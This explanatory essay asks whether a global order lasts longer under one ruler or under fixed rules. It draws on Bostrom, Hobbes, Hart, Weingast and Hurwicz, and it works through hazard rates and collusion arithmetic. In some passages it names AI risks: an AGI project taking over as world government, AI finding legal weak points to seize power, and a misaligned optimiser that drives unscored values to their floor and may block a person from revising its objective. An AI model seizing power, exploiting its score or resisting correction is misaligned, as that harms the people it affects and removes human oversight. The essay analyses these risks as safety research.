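# Would a Global Order Last Longer Under One Ruler or Under Fixed Rules?

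## What a singleton is, and its agent-based and rule-based forms

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a tool for thinking about the long-run future of humanity. A singleton could be a ruler, such as a world dictator, or a body of rules with no person in charge. How long each kind would last matters more than how long an ordinary state lasts, because no rival could replace a singleton that went wrong.

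Bostrom gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. He counts the United Nations and the League of Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, but the United Nations has neither power. Even a true government of the whole Earth would fall short if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach, because it could still face threats from outside.

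Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their representatives decide what it does, and a superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else can threaten it or thwart its plans. A more abstract example is a moral code that enforces itself. If the code requires followers to treat one another better than outsiders, then once enough people follow it and can tell who complies, an outsider does better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone has adopted it. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, so a universal habit of politeness would not qualify. Nobody gives orders in such a world, but he counts the code together with the people who hold it as an "agency" in a broad sense.

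He also remarks that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they emerge. This brief remark applies to singletons in general, so it does not favour rulers over rules. His earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) has a similar condition for a stable alliance of leading powers that enforces basic laws on its members. The alliance would need to have no outside competitors and to run its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise.

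The stress on internal challenges follows from the definition, since a singleton has no foreign rivals. Foreign powers ended many past orders. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions extremely durable, gives the example of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lost a war and collapsed after twelve years. Bostrom treats the absence of rivals as a danger, because a badly run state today loses ground or emigrants to its neighbours, or has to face their armies, and a badly run singleton would be under none of those pressures. Having no rivals also means that, natural disasters aside, a singleton can only fail from within.

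### A scale from ruler to rule

In an agent-based order, one mind or small group, such as a dictator, a junta or an AI, makes the final decisions. In a rule-based order, final authority lies in a text or procedure that binds everyone, including the people who enforce it. Most feasible arrangements fall between these extremes, because a dictator's officers need some rule for deciding whose orders count, and someone has to apply the text in a rule-based order.

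Near the agent-based end, a monarch under a law of succession may decide everything except who rules next. That rule can matter a great deal for how long the order lasts, since rivals may fight for power when a ruler dies. Near the rule-based end, a text governs everything, but a constitutional court of a few judges has the final say on what it means.

AI could also produce mixed cases. In the work-in-progress note *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) imagine that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) grows into a de facto world government. The project would have to choose a constitution for its AGI to follow. They think the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board ultimate authority wherever the constitution is unclear and over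 any change to it. This order would be rule-based on paper, but it belongs much closer to the agent-based end because the board would decide what counts as unclear and could rewrite the rest.

The number of people who hold power is a separate matter from how tightly rules bind them. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) defines a *k*-oligarchy as a voting rule that follows the strict majority of a fixed set of *k* voters, so a dictatorship is a 1-oligarchy. In a quasi-dictatorship, one voter has a veto but needs a partner from a given set to pass anything. Judged only by the number of people in power, nine generals and nine judges are both a 9-oligarchy, even though the judges must derive their decisions from a text and the generals may decide as they like.

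### Four ways of failing

An order can fail from within without anyone overthrowing it. The everyday versions are familiar.

Capture happens when a person or faction gains control of the ruler, or of the bodies that apply the rules, and uses that control for its own ends. For example, one family and its friends might gradually fill the elected committee that allocates a tennis club's courts, then start giving themselves the Saturday mornings. Capturing a ruler may take only one well-placed adviser who controls what the ruler hears, or, with an AI ruler, the technicians who retrain it. Capturing a set of rules usually requires control of several bodies, because courts, police and inspectors are separate.

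MacAskill and Hadshar roughly estimate how much less likely autocracy becomes when several leaders must collude to bring it about. If each national leader has a 20% chance of wanting autocracy, and *n* leaders would have to collude, the chance is 0.2 to the power *n*. With four leaders that is 0.16%. They call the model very simplified, and its weakness is the assumption that each leader's chance is independent of the others'. Leaders who work together, face the same crisis and stand to share the same prize may well come to want autocracy together. Automated policing could also undo the protection that separate bodies give, even with the law still in force. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that companies developing AI agents could direct them to enforce certain laws, or not to enforce them, for business reasons, and that authoritarian governments could use such agents against dissent.

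A school's dress code asks for "smart shoes". Thirty years ago that meant black leather, and now it includes clean trainers, though the wording is the same. Texts typically change this way, as the people who apply them reinterpret the words. A ruler's aims can change in the same way, because they are also held in words and concepts. A ruler who has sworn to protect the people can gradually come to count fewer people as "the people". Finnveden and colleagues see the same difficulty for AI systems. They point out that most goals refer to other concepts the system has learned, and if those concepts shift as it learns more, it is unclear what happens to the goal.

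Whether reinterpretation is a failure depends on what one wanted to keep. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for how a country might write and revise the principles that govern its AI models, borrows from a school of constitutional law which holds that a constitution should respond to changing circumstances and values. On this view, a constitution that is too fluid loses its function, while one that is too rigid comes to misrepresent its society and loses its legitimacy. The proposal therefore keeps foundational commitments such as human rights relatively fixed and leaves operational provisions open to revision. If that is right, some reinterpretation helps a text last longer, but less of the original survives.

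A loophole is conduct that satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, as when a child told to be in bed by nine is in bed at nine, reading a comic by torchlight. The parent can close the loophole the same evening by adding "and asleep". A ruler can act just as quickly, provided the ruler finds out, which officials who meet a quota only on paper work hard to prevent. A fixed text has to wait for an amendment, or for a judge willing to stretch the wording, which is reinterpretation. So a rule-based order under pressure from loopholes tends to swap one kind of failure for another. Loopholes may also become easier to find. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists finding legal weak points in constitutional safeguards among the ways exclusive access to advanced AI could help someone seize power.

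Drift in enforcement is slower and harder to notice. Suppose the speed limit is 50. Police stop drivers at 55, some years later only at 60, and later still mostly those with out-of-town plates. The rule hasn't changed, but how strictly it applies, and to whom, has. A dictator's enforcement can drift in the same way if he grows tired or fond of certain families. With a posted limit, anyone can measure the gap between the rule and its enforcement, but a ruler may have no stated standard, so drift looks just like a change of mind. Machines might prevent this drift by enforcing every rule every time, but *Superintelligence and Law* warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct efforts to reform the law. Reform has often begun with people breaking a law openly while the authorities looked away.

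### What has to persist

Anyone who claims that an order "lasted" needs to specify whether they mean the office-holder, the text, or the values and outcomes the order was meant to secure, because one of these can last while another does not.

In 1921 Lenin reversed Soviet Russia's economic policy while remaining its ruler, ending the forced requisition of grain and allowing private trade again. The United States Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under the Fourteenth Amendment in 1896 and forbade it in schools in 1954, though the amendment's wording had not changed. Founders can even outlive what they founded. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* mentions the emperor Diocletian, who gave up the Roman throne, presumably believing that the system of shared rule he had built would hold without him, but the system did not last.

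The choice of what has to last, whether the office-holder, the text or the values, can decide the comparison before any evidence is considered. A dictator who reverses every policy in a fifty-year reign counts as perfectly stable if only the office-holder matters, as does a constitution that judges have reinterpreted beyond recognition if only the text matters. Both look much less stable when judged by values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether events this century could shape the very long run, favours this standard and treats the persistence of values as much more important than the survival of a particular individual or regime. It is the best of the three standards for asking what kind of world people would live in, but changes in values are harder to observe than a coup or a repeal, which historians can date to the day.

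An institution can preserve its values without fixing its policies. Among the goals that Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve are a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, and the requirement that civilisation make its decisions democratically. An institution with the last of these goals might change its laws every year and still meet it. They suggest it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. This gives a usable test of whether a rule-based order has lasted, because rules can name the legitimate routes of change in advance. The test works poorly for rulers, because if the ruler's own will is the endorsed route, every change of heart is legitimate and the order can hardly fail while the ruler lives.

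### Hazard rates and lock-in

Lifespans are easier to compare using the hazard rate, the chance that an order ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the rate *h* is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the half-life, the time by which half of such orders would have ended, is 0.693/*h*. An order with a half-life of 20 years has a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year and a 1 in 32 chance of lasting 100 years. A half-life of a million years requires a rate of about 1 in 1.4 million a year, which is 50,000 times lower.

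Hazards from independent causes add up, so the second figure is very hard to meet. An order that eliminated capture, loopholes and drift, but still had a one-in-ten-thousand risk of hostile reinterpretation each year, would have a half-life of about 7,000 years, less than one per cent of the target.

The same arithmetic shows how much it matters whether we measure the survival of a constitution's text or of its original meaning. Suppose that each year a constitution has a 0.5% chance of being repealed and a 3% chance of its judges abandoning that meaning (both numbers are invented). The text has a half-life of about 139 years, while the meaning, which either event would end, has a half-life of about 20.

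A constant hazard rate is a simplification, since the rate could fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution would not need to be perfectly stable at the start, because it could invest in becoming more stable. Suppose the order with a 3.5% hazard rate saw that rate halve every twenty years. The yearly risks, summed over all future time, would then add up to about 1, and the chance that the order never ends would be about e^(−1), or 37%. A poor record in the early decades therefore does not rule out an enormous lifespan, if the rate keeps falling. The case for million-year stability has to show that AI could push the rate down that far, for a ruler or for a set of rules.

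Writers on these questions call the extreme outcome lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. Their most important case is global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might come to adopt many different values; after it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others.

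The 2022 definition of lock-in is deliberately based on probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord had described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change, which leaves open who is unable to change them. A dictator could always choose differently, and beings designed to dislike a certain change could still, in some sense, make it. Forethought, which calls the 2022 definition the best available, makes the same point about powerful agents who could alter society but won't. It also accepts that there is no sharp line between lock-in and milder forms of lasting influence, because "notable" uncertainty has no fixed threshold.

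Lock-in in this sense can occur even while institutions keep changing. If one country became the world's dominant power, its victory could close off most possible futures even if its system of government later changed many times. Both forms of singleton can meet the definition. Forethought's essay gives examples including a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and a constitution enforced by an AGI that has no other goal. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their wording does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

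## Whether rules can be enforced without a ruler above them

A set of rules is a separate form of singleton only if it can bind the people who enforce it. Thomas Hobbes argued that no law can do this. If he was right, every rule-based order is an agent-based order whose ruler is hard to identify, so there are not two forms to compare.

### Hobbes's regress

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after England's Parliament tried and beheaded the king. In chapter 26 he argues that the legislator in any state is the sovereign, whether one person or an assembly, and that the sovereign is not bound by its own laws because it can repeal them at any time. Someone who has vowed to give up sugar is in the same position, since he can release himself from the vow whenever he likes.

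In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes includes the belief that the sovereign must obey the law among the beliefs that destroy states. If the law stands above the sovereign, he argues, somebody must have the power to judge and punish the sovereign, and that somebody is then the real sovereign. If the new sovereign must obey the law too, it needs a judge of its own, and that judge needs another, "and so continually without end". No state has an endless line of judges, so the line has to stop at a person or body that nobody judges, and that person or body rules.

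Hobbes makes a similar argument about interpretation. Every written law needs interpreting, and people can misread a commentary as easily as the law itself, so the commentary needs interpreting too. Whoever gives the final interpretation decides what the law is. Hobbes would have concluded that a country where nine constitutional judges have the last word is ruled by those judges.

The regress assumes that anyone who can punish another person must rank above them, but the power to punish can also run in a circle. If Ann can punish Bob, Bob can punish Carol and Carol can punish Ann, all three have a judge and none of them is on top. Hobbes knew of constitutions that divided power and expected them to end in civil war. He thought a country had three factions instead of one government if an assembly controlled taxes, one man commanded, and making laws took the consent of both and of a third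 party. But his expectation of civil war is a prediction about how people behave, which experience could prove wrong, so it is much weaker than the logical proof that the regress seems to offer.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, made a different version of the argument in *Political Theology* (1922). The book opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning an emergency in which the state suspends its normal law. Schmitt argued that a constitution can name who may act in an emergency but can't describe every emergency in advance, or the measures each will require. Someone must therefore decide that an emergency exists and that the ordinary rules no longer apply. In Schmitt's view, that person was sovereign all along, even if decades without an emergency had hidden this.

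Germany's constitution at the time tried to divide this power. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures but required him to withdraw them if parliament demanded it. Schmitt is right that no such clause can guarantee that the president will obey it, but it doesn't follow that the president decides. If he and parliament disagree, the outcome depends on which of them the soldiers, officials and taxpayers obey. Declaring an emergency doesn't settle the matter if the army stays in its barracks, and perhaps nobody knows beforehand whom these people will obey.

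### Two kings called Rex

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) criticized this line of thought in *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law*. His main target was John Austin, the nineteenth-century jurist who turned Hobbes's idea into a general theory of law. For Austin, a society has law when most people habitually obey a sovereign who habitually obeys nobody.

Hart imagines an absolute monarch, Rex, who has reigned for so long that his people habitually obey him. Then Rex dies, and his son Rex II issues his first order. Nobody has ever obeyed Rex II. The people's habit of obeying his father gives him no right to command and doesn't even make it likely that they will obey him. On Austin's theory, the country has no lawmaker until they form a habit of obeying a new ruler.

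Real monarchies close this gap with a rule, for example that the eldest son succeeds. Under such a rule, Rex II's first order is law before anyone has obeyed it. Hart explains how a rule differs from a habit. Everyone in a village may go to the cinema on Saturdays without minding if somebody stays at home. When a group has a rule, its members criticise people who break it, and most of them, including those at fault, accept that the criticism is justified. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way and think that everyone ought to. A rule can also apply to whoever is the eldest living descendant, so it can cover people not yet born, which a habit of obeying Rex can't.

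*Austin on sovereignty*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, considers a possible defense of Austin, that people were in the habit of obeying the king and both Rexes were king. But if Rex II's brother Bruce also claims the throne, that habit doesn't settle which brother is king, and a rule of succession is needed.

Laws outlive lawmakers for the same reason. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, long after people had stopped obeying George II, in whose reign it was passed. Hobbes held that an old law remains law because the present sovereign, who could repeal it, lets it stand. Hart replies that modern courts apply a Victorian statute that nobody has repealed and ignore one that Parliament repealed under Edward VII. They tell the two apart by a rule about what counts as law, without asking what the present sovereign silently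 wants.

Hart's account of legal limits answers the regress by showing that a limit on the highest lawmaker doesn't need a still higher lawmaker to impose it. If the accepted rule that makes Rex the lawmaker also says he cannot authorize imprisonment without trial, the courts treat any attempt to do so as void. Rex has failed to make a law, much as a chess player who slides a knight along a diagonal has failed to make a move. He hasn't disobeyed a superior, because he has none.

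Rules have a clear advantage wherever rulers die. Suppose that reigns average twenty years and that, without an accepted rule of succession, each handover has a 50% chance of breaking the order. The order then survives 200 years, or ten handovers, about one time in a thousand. If a rule cuts the risk at each handover to 5%, the order survives about 60% of the time. These risk figures are invented for illustration. Dynasties benefit from such a rule as much as republics do, and the rule outlasts each king. The advantage would disappear under a ruler who never died, because there would be no handovers.

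Hart also accepts that a society's acceptance of a rule at one moment "does not guarantee its continued existence", and that a revolution may end it. *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a later chapter of his book, explains whose acceptance matters. Ordinary citizens need only obey, from any motive, including fear. Judges and other officials must also treat the basic rules as a shared standard and criticise one another for departing from them. If each judge followed the constitution only for his own part, and did not criticise colleagues who departed from it, the legal system would break down. So a rule-based order lasts as long as its officials go on holding one another to the rules. This does not explain why a judge or a general would do so when a ruler is offering money or threatening prison.

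### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Game theory offers one reason parties might enforce rules without a ruler. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that most writing on the subject assumes either a government already able to punish lawbreakers or citizens who already prefer to obey. They look instead for an enforcement equilibrium, in which each party finds it worthwhile to punish breaches because it expects the others to do so too. The punishment can be as ordinary as refusing to work or trade with the offender.

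*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) had already applied this idea to rulers, treating the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. The game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. He moves first, and can respect the rights of both groups, attack one group (by seizing its property, say) or attack both. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to challenge him or give in. If both challenge him, the attack fails and he loses power. If only one does, the attack succeeds and he stays in power.

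The payoffs are invented to rank the outcomes in the order the argument requires. While the ruler respects everyone, he gets 5 a year and each group gets 10. A successful attack moves 3 from each victim to the ruler. A challenger loses 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds, and a ruler who falls gets 0. The table lists the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

| What the groups do | Ruler attacks A alone | Ruler attacks both |
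|---|---|---|
| Neither challenges | 8, 7, 10 | 11, 7, 7 |
| Only A challenges | 8, 6, 10 | 11, 6, 7 |
| Only B challenges | 8, 7, 9 | 11, 7, 6 |
| Both challenge | 0, 9, 9 | 0, 9, 9 |

If the ruler attacks both groups, A's payoff from challenging him is 9 if B also challenges him and 6 if B doesn't. Giving in yields 7 either way. B is in the same position, so both groups do best by resisting together, but each would rather give in than resist alone.

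An attack on A alone is harder to stop. Whatever A does, B gets 10 by staying out and 9 by helping, so B stays out. A would get 6 by fighting alone and 7 by giving in, so it gives in. The ruler then gets 8, compared with the 5 he would get by attacking no one. If the three meet only once, he will always attack somebody.

B's calculation changes if the same choice comes up every year. Suppose each group expects the other to defend it each time, but also expects that if either fails once, neither will help again and the ruler will rob them both from then on. By staying out, B now saves 1 this year and loses 3 every year afterwards. If B values next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's, the later losses are worth 3*d*/(1−*d*), which exceeds 1 whenever *d* is above a quarter. Even a fairly short-sighted group will therefore help the other, and a ruler who expects that will leave both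 alone. No one has authority over the ruler in this arrangement, and neither group could remove him by itself.

Enforcement without a higher ruler requires each group to believe that the other will treat the same act as a breach. When the ruler attacks both groups, A gains from a challenge only if it thinks B is at least one-third likely to join. Suppose both understand that the ruler must not tax "excessively". If A finds a new tax excessive, it has no idea whether B agrees. But if the constitution requires a parliamentary vote for every tax and the ruler imposes one without a vote, A can be fairly sure that B also sees a breach. A clear limit also helps B as a bystander. When the ruler seizes A's land, B can check whether a court ordered it, without working out who is in the right. A clear text lets people who have force use it at the same moment, though it supplies none itself. Hadfield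 and Weingast expect legal order only where the law has certain qualities, including stability, openness and clarity. Every constitution has vague clauses, which coordinate people poorly.

England in the 1680s fits the pattern well. Charles II moved against the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep his brother James from the throne, and the Tories mostly went along. Once James was king, he turned on Tory office-holders and the Tories' Church too, and in 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. Whigs and Tories still disliked each other, but the Bill of Rights of 1689 gave them a common list of things that no king might do, such as raising money without Parliament's consent.

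A ruler can also break up the alliance by sharing what he takes. Suppose he gives B 1 of the 3 he takes from A each year. B now gets 11, more than it would get from a law-abiding ruler, and its only reason to defend A is the fear of becoming a victim itself. If a patient B puts the chance of remaining the favourite at *q*, and otherwise expects to become a victim on 7 a year, it should defend A only when *q* is below three-quarters. This predatory arrangement can be as stable as the lawful one. Weingast says the asymmetries between citizens are difficult to resolve without central direction, and Hadfield and Weingast say they cannot yet explain how to build legal order where it doesn't exist.

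### Guarding the guardians

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) rejects the claim, sometimes made by economists, that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only his own behaviour, enforces itself. The claim covers only the moves that the rules allow, but in what Hurwicz calls the true game, players can also cheat. An auction may give every bidder good reason to bid honestly and still go wrong because one of them bribes the auctioneer.

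This criticism applies only partly to Weingast's game, since the ruler's crime is already one of the moves. But a real ruler could also arrest B's leaders before attacking A, or close the newspapers so that neither group learns what has happened to the other. Either would stop the groups from acting together without changing the constitution.

Hurwicz's lecture takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that it was no use setting guards on wives because nobody could trust the guards. A second guard to watch the first would need a third, and Hurwicz agrees that a society would soon run out of guards. But he lists several ways to avoid an endless chain of guards. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, follow the rules out of conviction and have enough standing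 to make others follow them. He thinks such people are rare but do exist, and that well-run societies try to choose their judges from among them. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with guard 2 watching guard 1, guard 3 watching guard 2, and guard 1 watching guard 3 as well as the treasure.

Where officials are elected, voters can act as the final check on them. Austin would have called these voters the sovereign, since he placed sovereignty partly or wholly in the electorate. Hart argued that this view fails. If nearly every adult votes, it implies that most people habitually obey themselves, and we need the rules of the election to determine who belongs to the electorate and what it has decided.

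Selfish officials also sometimes enforce rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs. Higher judicial officials, many of them hoping for promotion, broke the scheme with a sting operation. He concludes that an endless chain of corrupt guardians is logically possible, but that enforcement is sometimes possible too. It depends on what the people in the society want, and he suggests Prohibition as a case where it failed. A circle of guards who watch one another works only if being watched keeps each guard honest, and three guards who get on well could instead split the treasure they are guarding.

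### When the balance fails

A joint challenge brings down the ruler in Weingast's game because he needs at least one of the two groups, whose members pay his taxes, staff his offices and serve in his army. If he needed neither, a joint challenge to an attack on both groups would fail and leave each with 6, instead of the 7 it would keep by giving in. Giving in would then be each group's best choice whatever the other did. Even a perfectly clear constitution would make no difference, because the groups would gain nothing by acting together. Hobbes would be right about such an order. Rulers have always depended on other people's work, but MacAskill and Hadshar think the first AGI project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy and quickly build its own army, a prospect they call speculative.

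The balance also fails if one party holds all the force. Suppose group B is the army. B can then remove the ruler on its own and A cannot, so B decides which limits to enforce. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the Roman emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who ruled for nine weeks. The Guard had the only serious force in the city but not in the empire, and Septimius Severus marched on Rome with legions from the Danube and dismissed the Guard.

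For its rules to outlast its rulers, a singleton needs something like those legions: several armed bodies, none of which can defeat all the others. But these bodies can fight one another, which is the danger Hobbes had in mind. Severus spent much of the next four years at war with two rival generals.

### How likely collusion is

Even where no single body can win alone, the leaders of the different bodies can agree to take over together. MacAskill and Hadshar put the chance that four leaders all want autocracy at 0.16% if each has a 20% chance of wanting it, but this holds only if the leaders' wishes are independent of one another.

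Suppose instead that each leader has a 10% chance of turning in normal times and a 60% chance in a grave crisis, and that they face a crisis one time in five. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The chance that all four turn is 0.8 × 0.1⁴ + 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%, sixteen times the original figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the crises.

Leaders might also act as a bloc, perhaps because one political movement has won power in every member country. Suppose this happens one time in ten and the bloc then has a 20% chance of turning, while the rest of the time the leaders act independently. The chance that all four turn is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.0016, or 2.1%.

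| Leaders who must collude | Independent | Shared crises | Sometimes a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

When the common cause is a crisis, adding leaders still helps, though each new one eventually cuts the risk by only 40%, rather than the 80% it would if they were independent. When the common cause is a bloc, adding leaders soon stops helping, and the risk never falls below 2% however many must agree. A reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, described something close to the bloc case in a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's note. He pointed out that voters often have more in common with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so a coalition of democracies might turn into a single polity with a single point of failure.

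The voting rules also matter, because they determine how many leaders have to collude. The note names eight democracies as the likeliest members of a joint AGI project. If any five of the eight could take control, 56 different groups could do it. The chance that at least five leaders turn is then about 1% even if they are independent, six times the chance that four particular leaders all do. MacAskill and Hadshar also favour weighted votes, partly because the United States would find them more acceptable. If the weights gave one country a majority, its leader could take control alone, and the risk would be back at 20%.

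However, leaders who each want autocracy have to agree on who will be the autocrat, and each has reason to fear that the others will cheat him. That could make successful collusion rarer than any of these figures, unless the plotters are content to rule as a junta.

A long-lived order would also face the risk of collusion again with every new set of leaders. If four new leaders take office every five years and each set has an independent chance of colluding, a risk of 0.16% per set gives the order a half-life of about 2,200 years. The 2.6% risk that shared crises produce shortens it to about 130 years.

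## Why written rules leave gaps, and how rules get changed

Even officials who never collude and sincerely try to follow the rules have to interpret them, because no text settles every case in advance. Reinterpretation and loopholes begin in the cases the text leaves open. A ruler can decide each new case himself, but because he has that freedom, nobody can rely on his promises.

### Vehicles in the park

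In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles. But a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a child's electric toy car shares some features with these and lacks others, and the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the ban applies, so someone has to choose. Rules work smoothly in most cases, but at some point it becomes uncertain how they apply, a feature Hart calls open texture. Guidelines for interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but, like the commentaries that Hobbes distrusted, can't remove it.

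Hart attributes gaps in rules to human limits as well as language. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they don't fully know what they want. A town council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than motorists' convenience, but it has never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. A later official can't rely on the council's intention about toy cars, because it had none. Even if he could ask the original councillors, they would be making a new decision.

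Lawmakers can try to avoid this by fixing a definition. If "vehicle" means anything with wheels, the park keeper needs no judgment, but he must turn away wheelchairs and let in hovercraft. Hart objects that such lawmakers settle "in the dark" questions that people could settle sensibly only when they arose. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* reads this as his main point, and argues that he was recommending a way of applying rules more than describing a fact about words. On that reading, lawmakers who cared above all about keeping their order's founding text could choose rigid definitions and accept the absurd results.

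The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought the problem went deeper. In his 1958 reply to Hart, he argued that the language of a rule could never determine any outcome by itself, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe that the ban was meant for a monument. If Fuller is right, even the plain cases are plain only because everyone shares an understanding of what the rule is for, and that understanding can fade.

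Some rules are much less open to dispute than others. Hart points out that it matters little which side of the road people drive on, as long as everyone knows which, and that very few circumstances could justify an exception. Americans have never seriously disputed how long a four-year presidential term lasts, but they have gone to court for generations over which punishments are "cruel and unusual". Founders who want their meaning to last would do well to use numbers and procedures wherever they can, though the values they care about most are usually the hardest to put that way.

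Hobbes thought that whoever gives the final interpretation makes the law. Hart disagreed, using the example of a cricket scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer credits a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the players can still say he was wrong because the scoring rule has not changed. The game is still cricket after a few such errors. But if the scorer regularly ignores the rule and the players accept this, they are playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A constitutional court could gradually turn a rule-based order into an agent-based one in the same way, with no clear date for the change.

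### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Economists found the same problem in business contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the usual explanation that a contract covering every contingency is impossible or too expensive to write. Courts also can't enforce terms that depend on facts nobody can prove.

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, building on Hart's earlier work with Sanford Grossman, asked who decides matters that a contract doesn't mention. They called the power to decide them the residual right of control, and in their theory, owning something means holding that right over it.

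Suppose a baker rents an oven under a lease that doesn't mention night baking. She could spend 10 developing a new loaf that would bring in 16 but has to bake overnight. If the landlord has the right to decide whether she can bake at night, he can wait until she has spent the money and then demand half of the 16 for his permission. That would leave her with 8, less than she spent, so the gap in the lease keeps her from developing the loaf even before anyone raises the question of night baking. If she owned the oven, she would develop the loaf and gain 6.

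*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* also describes contracts that leave gaps on purpose, because the parties expect a third party with better information to fill them later. A constitutional court fills gaps in a constitution this way. The landlord's demands are limited because the baker can look for another oven, but people living under a singleton have no alternative. The more a global constitution leaves open, the more powerful a seat on its final court becomes, and the harder factions will work to capture it.

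### Rules that use a stand-in

From 1696 England taxed houses by the number of their windows. Parliament wanted to tax wealth, but collectors could count windows from the street. Some householders reduced their tax by bricking up windows, though they were no less wealthy, and Parliament did not repeal the tax until 1851. Many loopholes arise like this, when lawmakers can't easily measure what they care about and base the rule on something they can measure. People can then change what is measured without changing what it was meant to represent. They may also damage something the lawmakers never thought to mention, such as the light and air in these houses.

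*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of such omissions. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and a machine changes the world to raise a score based on only some of them. If the machine's work settles at a final state, every feature missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score, so it would not have finished.

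Their illustration is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score it only on the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so each extra point of any quantity uses more of that total than the point before. The table adds invented starting values and assumes that no quantity can fall below zero.

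| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | What designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. The designers also benefit at first, so the rule looks like a success in its early years. After the midpoint, each further gain in the score makes the service worse, until it is worse than it was at the start.

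The floor at zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be as large as you like if an omitted feature can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for example, when the effects of the features add together and the benefit from each extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero for every feature. The result doesn't depend on how the machine does its work.

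Revising the score can prevent the loss, but only under certain conditions. If the machine might wreck an omitted feature for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and cuts omitted features only to free resources for the scored ones, the person can make steady progress by scoring whichever features would currently benefit most from extra resources and revising the list before the world has changed much. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right features to score at the start, but diversity and well-being need the resources more after the midpoint. This progress is no longer guaranteed if the machine changes the world faster than the person can react or stops the person from revising the list.

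They also consider a machine that leaves every unscored feature unchanged. This prevents the loss too, and combined with regular revision it leads to the best possible outcome. But somebody would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

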